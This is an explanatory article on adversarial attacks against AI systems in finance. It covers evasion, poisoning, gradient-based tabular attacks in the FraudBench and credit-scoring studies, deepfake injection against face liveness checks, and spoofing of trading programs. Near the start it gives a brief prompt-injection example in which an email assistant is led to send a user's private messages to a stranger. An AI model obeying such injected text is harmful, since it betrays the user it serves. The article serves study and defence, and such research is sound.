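# Adversarial robustness of AI in finance, healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure

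## What it means to attack an AI system, and what differs between sectors

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when someone chooses its inputs, or the data it learns from, to make it fail. These systems mostly learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank's fraud detector learns from past payments, and a hospital's scan reader learns from past scans. Such a system can be right on nearly every ordinary case and still fail on one built to fool it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to build inputs that fool neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image and language software.

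The mathematics of an attack is much the same in a bank as in a waterworks. Sectors differ mostly in who would want to attack the model, what the attacker can access, and what happens after the model gives a wrong answer.

### The basic attacks

Email gives an example of each main type of attack. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, as when a spammer pads an advertisement with words typical of legitimate email. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), traces the field back to tricks of this sort. A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from so that it later fails. Vassilev and colleagues describe how, around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, whose spam filter kept learning from new mail. They hoped to corrupt the filter so that later malicious messages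 would get through.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to go through their email, and one message contains a command to send private messages to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking language models, that the usual targets are assistants that read material from third parties and can act on it.

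Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and at most can send the model inputs and see its answers. This is often enough, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand such queries. A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target, because the attacker builds the altered input on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4 percent of them wrong when the images were altered with full knowledge of that kind of network, and 40.9 percent wrong when the alterations were built on a related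 network that had been trained differently. The transfer attack was much less effective, but that may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Few real attackers enjoy white-box access. Researchers test with it anyway because it shows how the model fares against the worst case.

Attacks are distinct from accidental errors, such as when a camera misreads a sign in fog or a scan reader does badly on images from an unfamiliar machine. Both Vassilev and colleagues and Tekeste and colleagues leave such errors out of the subject. The distinction matters in practice because an error that occurs on one input in a million is rare by accident, but an attacker who finds that input can submit it every day. Average accuracy, which is what most product testing measures, is therefore a poor measure of resistance to attack.

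Attacking an AI model also differs from ordinary computer intrusion. A thief who steals a password and alters a payment after the fraud detector has approved it has not attacked the detector. Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks on the platform a model runs on as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. In practice the two can overlap, because an attacker may break into a computer to reach the training data or the sensor feed. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that altering inputs is only one of the methods an attacker can use to make a deployed model fail.

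### The usual laboratory test

Most published robustness scores come from one test, designed for images. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out as ordinary training turned around. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its error small. The attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the error large:

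$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i} \; \text{loss}(\theta,\; x + \delta,\; y)$$

Here *x* is the input, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and *y* is the right answer. The model's parameters are θ, and the attacker's change is δ. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget. The attacker may alter every value in the input, but none by more than ε (epsilon). For photographs a typical ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A tester runs the search on each item in a test set and reports the share that the model still gets right.

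A toy spam filter with two features shows how the search works. The first feature, *x*₁, measures how many suspicious words a message contains, and the second, *x*₂, measures how many ordinary ones, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter computes a score of 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 0.5 and blocks the message if the score is above zero. In this example, a spam message has *x*₁ = 0.50 and *x*₂ = 0.40, and the attacker has a budget of ε = 0.05.

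| Message | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | blocked |
| Both values raised by 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | blocked |
| Worst case within the budget | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 | delivered |

Raising both values slightly increases the score, which works against the spammer. To lower the score the most, the spammer decreases the value with the positive weight and increases the value with the negative weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.05 × (3 + 2) = 0.25. This is more than the original margin of 0.20, so the message gets through. The same attack works for any ε above 0.04, but fails at ε = 0.03.

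Changing two features shifts the score only slightly, but an image has many thousands of features, and the shifts add up. With 1,000 features and an average weight of 2.5, a budget of 0.0001 per feature would move the score by the same 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this accumulation as the main reason why changes too small to see can overturn a model's answer. They trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on unaltered images and 99 percent on images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. GoogLeNet, a much larger network, changed its answer about a photograph after pixel changes no larger than the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record.

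For a linear model, the worst change can be calculated from the weights, as in the table. For a neural network, testers have to search for it, usually by following the gradient, which lists how fast the error rises as each input value increases. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction given by the gradient's signs. Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, describe its aim as "the most damaging small perturbation". Mądry and colleagues recommend many small steps rather than relying on a single one, with a correction each time the search goes outside the budget.

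When a tester finds no damaging change, either none exists or the search missed it, so a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. Rando and colleagues describe even this simplified version of the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

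### Why the test travels badly

Using the budget ε means assuming that a small change leaves the right answer the same and that nobody will notice it. Both assumptions are roughly true for photographs, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible to a person but counts as a large change under the test. They also looked for a real product whose attacker would need an undetectable alteration, and found no compelling example.

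It is harder to define a "small" change to loan and payment records. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) gives the example of a fraud detector that sees only an amount, 200 dollars, and a device, an Android phone. Switching to an iPhone can't be classed as a small or large change, because there is no distance defined between the two devices. Slightly changing every column as if it were a number also breaks the relationships between columns. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) applied the fast gradient sign method to a standard table of census records, and the altered records visibly departed from the pattern of the real ones.

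Researchers have tried two fixes. The first still requires changes to go unnoticed, but judges this by what a human checker would look at. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives more weight to changes in features an expert is likely to examine, and *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) does something similar for fraud analysts. The second, used in the cost-and-utility paper, drops invisibility and considers what each change costs the fraudster and how much the fraud brings in. This seems a better starting point for payments, since hiding a change only helps if someone is checking. Under both approaches, the fraudster can alter only some fields, and the values must stay consistent with each other.

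Sensor readings are also linked to one another. Water pumped out of one tank has to turn up somewhere else, so a set of readings can be impossible together even if each looks plausible. The nearest well-studied parallel is software that watches network traffic for intruders. Vassilev and colleagues report that two separate efforts in network security both found that methods borrowed from work on images produced inputs that could not exist. The budget also fits sensors poorly, because it lets the attacker change every reading a little, whereas someone who controls a single sensor can make it report any value but cannot change the others.

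Conversations have no sensible ε, the limit on how far an attacker may change an input. An image attack starts from a particular picture and must stay close to it, but someone trying to extract dangerous advice from a chatbot can write anything, over as many turns as the system allows. Success is also harder to score, because whether a paragraph of advice is harmful is a matter of judgement, while a misread digit is plainly wrong. Testers often leave that judgement to another language model, which has weaknesses of its own. Prompt injection is easier to score because testers can check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending an email.

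The laboratory test is still useful. Rando and colleagues defend narrow, well-defined problems because they let researchers tell whether they are making progress, and they treat resistance to small changes as necessary for robustness, though far from sufficient. A poor score is therefore a warning to a bank or hospital, but even a good score leaves most of what they need to know unanswered.

### Four questions for any attack

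Four questions cover most of what the test leaves out:

1. Who gains from the attack?
2. What can that person actually change?
3. What stands between a wrong output and harm?
4. Who decides that the system is robust enough?

The attacker's gain comes first because an attack that profits nobody may never happen. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known "real-world" attacks and found a recurring type in which academics had fooled a live product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. People who do stand to gain usually choose the easiest method. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue this from real cases, including a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain,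 they identified 100 that were built to evade it. The makers of these pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation common in research papers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of traffic-watching software, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a detector doesn't record the attacks that evade it.

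Attackers vary widely in what they can change. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or put a thick border around it, because viewers will tolerate that as long as they can see the fight. A test that allowed only invisible changes would miss these attacks. They also point out that a vandal can knock over a stop sign instead of adding the subtle markings that researchers have put great effort into developing to make a car's camera misread it.

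The fallen sign also shows why a wrong output and a harmful outcome need separate names. Model-level success means fooling the model, and system-level success means causing the wrong outcome in the whole product or process. Designers of self-driving cars already have to allow for signs blown down by the wind, so a misread sign need not cause a crash. In the phishing case, human analysts reviewed the pages the detector was unsure about. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of longer chains of software. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, therefore means little unless the reader knows which goal the researchers counted. An attack could fool a model 99 times in 100 without ever causing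 the outcome the attacker wanted, while an attack that rarely fools the model can still cause harm if staff have stopped checking the model's output.

Technical researchers mostly leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation because, they argue, the answer depends too heavily on the application. Tekeste and colleagues assign the question to governance, a separate layer that can require a company to test its system and document the results but does not itself make any model harder to fool. Different bodies have the power to set that requirement in banking, medicine, transport and utilities.

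## Fraud and credit models: the FraudBench experiments

When someone pays by card or applies for a loan, software gathers the details into a record, and a model gives the record a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated risk of fraud or default. If a payment scores above the bank's threshold, the bank may block it or pass it to an investigator. A lender may refuse a loan if the application scores above its threshold. The attacker tries to bring the score of a fraudulent payment or high-risk application below the threshold.

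Some inputs to a card-fraud model, such as the amount, come straight from the transaction. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that these models usually also use figures that combine many earlier transactions. A model can therefore classify the same 200-dollar purchase as routine on one card and suspicious on another, and a thief who has only the card number may not know how the model will classify it.

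### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Nearly all payments are legitimate, so a fraud model has very few examples of fraud to learn from. In one widely used set of card payments, 0.17 percent are frauds. Among 100,000 such payments, 170 would be frauds, and a model that approved everything would be right 99.83 percent of the time. Suppose a useful model flagged 300 payments, of which 120 were frauds. It would have wrongly flagged 180 legitimate payments and missed 50 frauds. With 230 mistakes, its accuracy would be 99.77 percent, slightly worse than approving everything.

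Fraud researchers therefore use two other figures. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 120 out of 300, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 120 out of 170, or 71 percent. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest payments, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the model ranks frauds above honest payments.

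A perfect ranking has an area under the precision-recall curve of 1. A random ranking scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data, which is 0.0017 for these card payments but 0.2 for a set of loans in which a fifth default. A score of 0.3 would be far above chance on the payments but only a little above it on the loans.

### What FraudBench tests

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a robustness score depends on the constraints placed on the attacker. Its experiments repeat the same attack on the same model, changing only those constraints. An earlier benchmark, TabularBench, tested neural networks on tabular data under such constraints but left out the tree-based models common in fraud detection.

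FraudBench uses four public datasets. To save computing time, the researchers kept a tenth of each and tested on a fifth of that. The last two columns below are calculated from those fractions.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Fraud or default | Test records | Frauds or defaults among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | card payments, anonymised | 284,807 | 0.17% | about 5,700 | about 10 |
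| IEEE-CIS | online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | about 11,800 | about 410 |
| Sparkov | simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | about 25,900 | about 160 |
| Lending Club | loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | about 26,800 | about 5,400 |

Ten frauds are too few to measure anything well. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds, and on CCFD the undefended neural network averaged 0.683 before any attack, with a standard deviation of 0.189. CCFD, which serves mainly as a control, also has scrambled fields, so nobody can say which combinations of values would be impossible.

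The benchmark covers three kinds of model. The first is a small neural network. The second is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is commonly used for fraud detection. The third averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum like the toy spam filter.

The main attack is a white-box gradient search that takes ten small steps. Its perturbation budget is 0.1, measured after each numerical column is rescaled by its standard deviation. Because the search needs gradients, its results are valid only for the neural network. With no restriction beyond this budget, the attack cut the network's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.626 to 0.005 on Sparkov. None of the altered records that changed a prediction on these two datasets could have existed.

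### The instalment rule

Lending Club records show why. Each one lists the amount borrowed *L*, the monthly interest rate *r*, the number of months *t* and the monthly instalment, and arithmetic ties the four together:

$$\text{instalment} = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1 percent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. If the attacker lowers the loan to 9,000, the instalment must fall to about 299 for the record to be valid. A gradient search that adjusts every column separately will almost never produce that figure, and a lender's software could reject the mismatch before the record reaches the model.

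An altered record that obeys such rules is feasible, and a field that a real attacker can change is mutable. Zeng and colleagues used the two ideas to run the attack in four ways:

- Unrestricted (Protocol A): the attack may change any field, and every altered record counts.
- Filtered afterwards (Protocol B): the attack runs in the same way, and a checker then throws out the records that break a rule.
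- Repaired at every step (Protocol C1): after each step the program corrects the record, for example by recalculating the instalment, and the attack continues from the corrected version. Mathematicians call this correction a projection.
- Repaired, with locked fields (Protocol C2): a mask also multiplies each proposed change by 1 if the field is mutable and by 0 if it isn't. A borrower can misstate income or the purpose of the loan but can't edit a credit bureau's files.

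The table gives the average number of feasible flips, meaning changed predictions on records that obey the rules. The precision-recall area follows in brackets.

| Attack on the neural network | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3.7 (0.105) | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.005) |
| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 (0.306) | 0 (0.433) | 0 (0.626) |
| Repaired at every step | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 93.7 (0.079) | 17.0 (0.440) |
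| Repaired, with locked fields | 2,832.3 (0.105) | 4.3 (0.412) | 13.0 (0.501) |

A bank that ran the unrestricted attack and then filtered out invalid records would conclude that its loan model was almost impossible to attack, since fewer than four of about 26,800 records got through. But this result only shows that the unrestricted attack was bad at producing valid records. An attacker who kept the instalment consistent from the start changed more than 2,800 predictions with the same budget.

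The filtered scores in brackets are misleading too. Zeng and colleagues describe them as scores on the records that survive the filter. On IEEE-CIS no altered records survived, yet the score is 0.433, exactly the network's score before any attack. This suggests that the program replaced each invalid record with the original, in which case the score provides almost no information about robustness.

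The score of 0.105 on Lending Club shows that the attack almost completely reversed the ranking, even when it could change only mutable fields. When a fifth of loans default, the worst possible ranking, with every defaulter placed below every borrower who repaid, scores about 0.11.

That result still overstates what dishonest borrowers could do. The published procedure treats good and bad records alike and counts a flip in either direction, but no honest borrower tries to look like a defaulter. Some feasible changes also involve no deception, such as requesting and receiving a loan of 9,000 instead of 10,000.

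### Why locking fields raised one count and lowered another

On Lending Club, the number of feasible flips rose from 2,071 with repairs alone to 2,832 when fields were also locked, even though locking leaves the attacker fewer options. Zeng and colleagues report that feasible flips made up 73 percent of all flips in the first case and 100 percent in the second, so the total was about 2,830 both times. Locking fields didn't reduce the total because the network depended heavily on fields that borrowers control.

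The locks changed how many of the flips were valid. The repair step on this dataset corrects only the instalment, so the attack could still break other rules, such as by giving an applicant more open accounts than accounts in total. Account counts come from the credit bureau, and locking those fields prevented this error.

On IEEE-CIS, the same division gives about 198 flips with repairs alone and about 4 with locked fields. Much of the useful information in that dataset is in internal figures that a fraudster can't edit, so locking them removed most of the attack's effect. A bank should compare the fields its model depends on with the fields a customer can change, because a realistic attacker is more dangerous when the overlap is larger.

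However, 4.3 flips is less reassuring than it seems. As the paper describes the procedure, the attack can never switch a card type, though a real fraudster can do so by using a different card. A model receives a category such as card type as a row of zeros and ones, perhaps (1, 0) for Visa and (0, 1) for Mastercard. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can move a Visa record only as far as (0.9, 0.1). The repair step then sets the largest number to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives Visa again.

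*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* tested that kind of switch on the same IEEE-CIS payments. The attacker could change three fields (card type, email domain and device type), each at an estimated dollar cost. With 10 dollars to spend per payment, the attack caused the models to misclassify 45 percent of the payments they had originally classified correctly, averaged over three models. With no spending limit, the figure was 68 percent. Average profit per successful attack ranged from about 10 to 125 dollars, depending on the model.

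Those prices are guesses, and the attacker could freely query the model's exact score, which a bank would not allow. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with 4.3 flips in about 11,800 records. FraudBench limits how much a number may change but assigns no price to any change, a gap that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. A thief with several stolen cards may find it easy to change the card type but impossible to make a small change to some internal figure.

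### Which model looks safest

The protocol also affects which model a bank would buy. To compare all three kinds of model, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored highest under the unrestricted attack, with 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost. After filtering, XGBoost scored highest with 0.548 and the neural network lowest with 0.432. On Lending Club, XGBoost led under the unrestricted attack, and the averaged model led after filtering, by only 0.007.

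The filtered order is probably close to the ranking on unaltered data, because on the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores before any attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with repairs or locked fields, so a bank can't yet use FraudBench to judge whether XGBoost would withstand a realistic attacker better than a neural network.

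Square Attack also appears to be too weak to test tree models well. On CCFD, XGBoost scored 0.774 against Square Attack but 0.002, no better than chance, against HopSkipJump, another black-box attack, which the researchers ran only as a partial check. If both attacks had the same budget, Square Attack missed nearly all of XGBoost's vulnerability.

### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training adds altered records, with their correct labels, to the data a model learns from. In FraudBench it was the best defence for the neural network on the three datasets with rules. Under the attack with repairs and locked fields, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping extreme values before they reached the model had no effect on the Lending Club score and lowered the other two.

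The Lending Club figure is suspiciously good, because the defended network did slightly better under attack than the undefended network did on unaltered records, where it scored 0.308. A study of peer-to-peer lending, in which a website matches borrowers with individual lenders, found a stronger form of the same pattern and offers an explanation.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used 396,030 Lending Club loans to study three models: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the design behind chatbots) adapted to tables. The gradient attacks could change only four numerical fields in each loan record, including income and debt-to-income ratio. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

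The table gives the transformer's AUC. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step attack described earlier, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold. Random corruption replaces some values with the lowest or highest value in their column.

| Training data | Unaltered test | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
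| With fast gradient sign records added | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With a mixture of attacks added | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The AUC figures in the first row understate the damage at the threshold. DeepFool cut the share of defaulters caught by the undefended transformer from 76 to 51 percent. The fast gradient sign method cut the logistic regression's AUC from 0.904 to 0.862 and the share of defaulters it caught from 76 to 65 percent.

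Training on the matching attack then raised the transformer's score to 0.980, well above its score on honest records. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this to the attack's fixed size: it shifts the same few fields by the same amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. Their detailed results support this. Each model approved the same share of good borrowers with and without the gradient attacks, so the attacks seem to have altered only the defaulters' records. In such a test, any record that shows the shift belongs to a defaulter. A real lender would have no such signal, because fraudsters vary their lies and honest applicants also round up their incomes.

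Resistance to one kind of tampering carried over poorly to others. Training on the fast gradient sign method didn't help the transformer against random corruption, and training on the mixture helped only slightly. The mixture was still the most balanced choice for the transformer and the neural network. The researchers found the same ordering on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender.

The perturbation budget is also a problem. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each column to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.1. The raw data include an annual income of $8.7 million, so unless the outlier filter removed it, a change of 0.1 would let an applicant add about $870,000 to their stated income.

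Random corruption also lowered the undefended transformer's AUC about as much as the fast gradient sign method did, so it is unclear how much optimising the attack adds. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests this for network traffic by comparing each attack with random noise of equal size. At the largest perturbation budget, the optimised attack got past XGBoost 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.1 percent for the noise. FraudBench doesn't compare its attacks with noise of equal size, so some of its flipped predictions may reflect a model that is sensitive to any change.

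A blunter defence is to delete every mutable field. The cost-and-utility paper tested this as a baseline, and accuracy fell from 75.5 to 68.5 percent on IEEE-CIS. On a set of home loans where 28 of the 33 fields were mutable, it fell from 68.0 to 55.6 percent, not far above a coin toss. The paper's own version of adversarial training, which accounted for the cost of the attacker's changes, worked well as long as the defender had guessed the attacker's budget correctly. A model trained to resist an attacker with 10 dollars did badly against one with 1,000 dollars.

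### Portfolio losses and economic stress

Two experiments try to translate drops in ranking scores into financial losses, which matter more to banks. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults, using full knowledge of the model and a perturbation budget of 0.05 on rescaled data. AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the expected loss on the whole portfolio rose by about 5 percent. Adversarial training raised AUC under attack only to 0.666, a far smaller recovery than in the peer-to-peer study.

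The reported 5 percent rise is in expected loss, which is a forecast. For each loan, it multiplies the model's predicted chance of default by the amount owed and the share of that amount lost in a default. A loan of 10,000 with a 5 percent predicted chance of default and 60 percent lost in a default has an expected loss of 300. If the borrower tricks the model into predicting 2 percent, the expected loss drops to 120, though the loan is as risky as before. Successful credit fraud therefore lowers expected loss. The attack pushed records towards the wrong answer in either direction, so the reported rise more likely comes from good borrowers whom it made look riskier.

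*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), also by Baviskar, tests whether attacks do more damage during economic stress. Using Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015, Baviskar trained one tree-based model on 166,027 loans made when the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, was below 15, and another on 100,976 loans made when it was above 20. Baviskar then applied the same attack to each model on 2,000 test loans. AUC fell by 0.045 for the calm period and by 0.088 for the stressed one, a ratio of 1.97. At a middle threshold, the share of defaulters missed rose from 0.9 to 2.3 percent in the calm period and from 1.6 to 5.8 percent in the stressed one.

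Other measures in the same experiment show the opposite. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the calm period and 38 in the stressed one, and expected loss also rose slightly more in the calm period. A more serious worry is that both models had a perfect AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, while Niewzwaag and colleagues reached about 0.90 on loans from the same company. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to how cleanly the chosen fields separate the two groups. In practice, such a score often means that a field, such as a payment recorded after the loan went bad, reveals the outcome. There was also no US recession in 2014 or 2015, only some volatile weeks in the stock market. The idea is plausible and worth testing on loans from a real downturn, but this experiment gives it little support.

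### From a fixed table to a live bank

None of these experiments ran against a bank's live system. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which trained a program by trial and error to find fraudulent payments that pass a detector, notes that only a handful of studies have attacked card-fraud detection. The main ones targeted the same research system, BankSealer. Secrecy is part of the reason. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, observes that private data make results hard to reproduce and that researchers still test many defences only on simplified benchmarks.

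Most differences between a live fraud detection system and a static table of transactions make attacks harder. Lunghi and colleagues point out that every trial payment needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money, and that too many attempts get the card blocked automatically. The attacker can't see some of the fields that matter, such as how much fraud a shop's card terminal has had in recent days. Approval isn't a clear sign of success either, because an investigator may review the payment later and block the card. The bank also keeps updating the model as customers' habits change, so what the attacker learned last month may no longer hold.

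If a bank trains its fraud model against an exaggerated threat, the model will raise more false alarms or miss more ordinary fraud every day. Lunghi and colleagues therefore want to know how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. They can't measure this with public datasets, because a card in a fixed table never gets blocked.

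## Attacks on working financial systems: face checks, trading programs and the Binance theft

Court files, police statements and company reports contain far more about attacks on identity checks, trading and cryptocurrency exchanges than about attacks on live fraud-scoring models. The role of learned models in these attacks varies widely. Fake video sent to an identity check has to fool a model directly. A false order or headline fools a trading program, which may or may not have learned its rules from data. In the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the attackers mostly deceived people and misused ordinary software.

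### How false video reaches a face check

A bank that opens accounts through an app has to check that applicants are who they claim to be. The applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. A model converts the face in each into a list of numbers and reports a match if the two lists are close enough. This comparison can't distinguish a person from a photograph of that person, so the bank adds a liveness test, usually a second model. Some tests ask the applicant to blink or turn their head. Others examine the image for signs of a screen, a mask or printed paper.

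In a presentation attack, an impostor holds a photograph or mask up to a working camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's feed with a prepared video, which may be a deepfake (footage that AI has generated or altered to show someone else's face). Injected video lacks the reflections and screen edges that some liveness tests look for, so a test's success against masks is weak evidence that it will detect injected video.

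Repeated attempts also help the impostor. If a liveness test stops 98 percent of fake videos, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, and a method that works once will probably work again.

In the best-known case, two people in China got past the face check of Shanghai's tax system, which was the same kind that banks use. According to MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, they bought face photographs and identity details on the black market, turned the photographs into video, and fed the video to the check in place of a live camera image. This let them register accounts in other people's names and send false invoices through a shell company. The scheme began in 2018, and ATLAS lists the proceeds as $77 million. But the South China Morning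 Post, reporting the prosecution in 2021, gave a similar sum as the value of the false invoices, and the pair probably earned much less.

The face comparison was arguably correct, since the video did show the person whose identity the pair had stolen. The liveness test wrongly passed the video, partly because the system accepted whatever the phone sent as camera footage. A better model might have detected the animation, but a check on the phone itself might have stopped the attack without any change to the model.

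Hong Kong police reported in February 2024 that fraudsters had used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts between July and September 2023. The fraudsters had used deepfakes to trick face recognition programs at least 20 times, and police arrested six people. At about the same time, Hong Kong police described a much larger fraud, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. Warnings about deepfakes often cite the two cases together, but the Arup fraud deceived a person and involved no face check.

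### Official warnings and vendors' counts

Official warnings suggest that this problem is growing but don't show how large it is. In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert on deepfake fraud. FinCEN said that banks had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, and that some criminals had opened accounts with faked identities and used them to launder money from other frauds. Much of the alert concerns doctored images of identity documents, so the fakes may have deceived a document checker or a member of staff. *Facing Reality?* (2022), by the European Union's police agency, Europol, lists fooling banks' identity checks among the criminal uses of deepfakes. A 2025 paper by the Monetary Authority of Singapore on the cyber risks of deepfakes treats the defeat of biometric checks separately from impersonation scams and false information,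 which is useful because each needs a different defence.

Companies that sell identity checks publish more dramatic numbers. iProov reported that face-swap attacks rose by 704 percent between the first and second halves of 2023. Group-IB, a security company, counted more than 1,100 deepfake attempts against one Indonesian lender in 2024. These figures are worth following up, but a percentage rise means little without the starting number, and not every attempt causes a loss. Vendors also see only their own customers' traffic, and they benefit when customers are worried about attacks.

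FinCEN notes that banks often detect faked identities when staff re-examine the documents used to open an account. Staff can also search online for a suspicious photograph, or notice that a customer's stated age doesn't match their face. This review happens after the model has accepted the customer, so it limits losses only if the new account can't borrow or move much money in the meantime. A low initial limit on transfers gives the reviewers time. The Shanghai scheme had apparently run for about two years before the authorities stopped it.

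### Spoofing: orders meant to be cancelled

Trading programs read the order book, an exchange's list of the prices and quantities at which people are offering to buy and sell. When buyers want far more shares than sellers are offering, the price tends to rise. In spoofing, a trader exploits this by placing large orders they intend to cancel, which gives others a false impression of demand, and then trading against the people or programs that respond.

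One common signal is the imbalance between the two sides, where *B* is the number of shares in buy orders and *S* the number in sell orders:

$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{B - S}{B + S}$$

In this invented example, 500 shares are already for sale, including 100 that a spoofer wants to sell at a good price.

| Moment | Buy orders | Sell orders | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 500 | 0 |
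| Spoofer adds 1,500 in buy orders | 2,000 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Spoofer has sold 100 and cancelled the false orders | 500 | 400 | 0.11 |

A program that buys whenever the imbalance passes 0.5 will buy the spoofer's shares, whether it learned that threshold from data or a programmer chose it. If the program is a learned model, this is an evasion attack, and it requires no break-in. Zeng and colleagues observe in their survey of attacks on financial AI that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels of this kind.

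A spoofer's perturbation budget depends on how much risk they will take, because someone may accept a false order before they cancel it. That risk can be very small, as the prosecution of US futures trader Michael Coscia showed. In 2011, Coscia used a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, and made about $1.4 million in under three months. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, in the first US criminal trial for spoofing, and he received a three-year prison sentence. JPMorgan Chase agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and US government debt.

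These cases establish that spoofing works on live markets, but the court records rarely show whether anyone fooled a machine-learning model. Prosecutors have to prove that the trader meant to cancel the orders, but they don't have to show how the victim's program made its decision.

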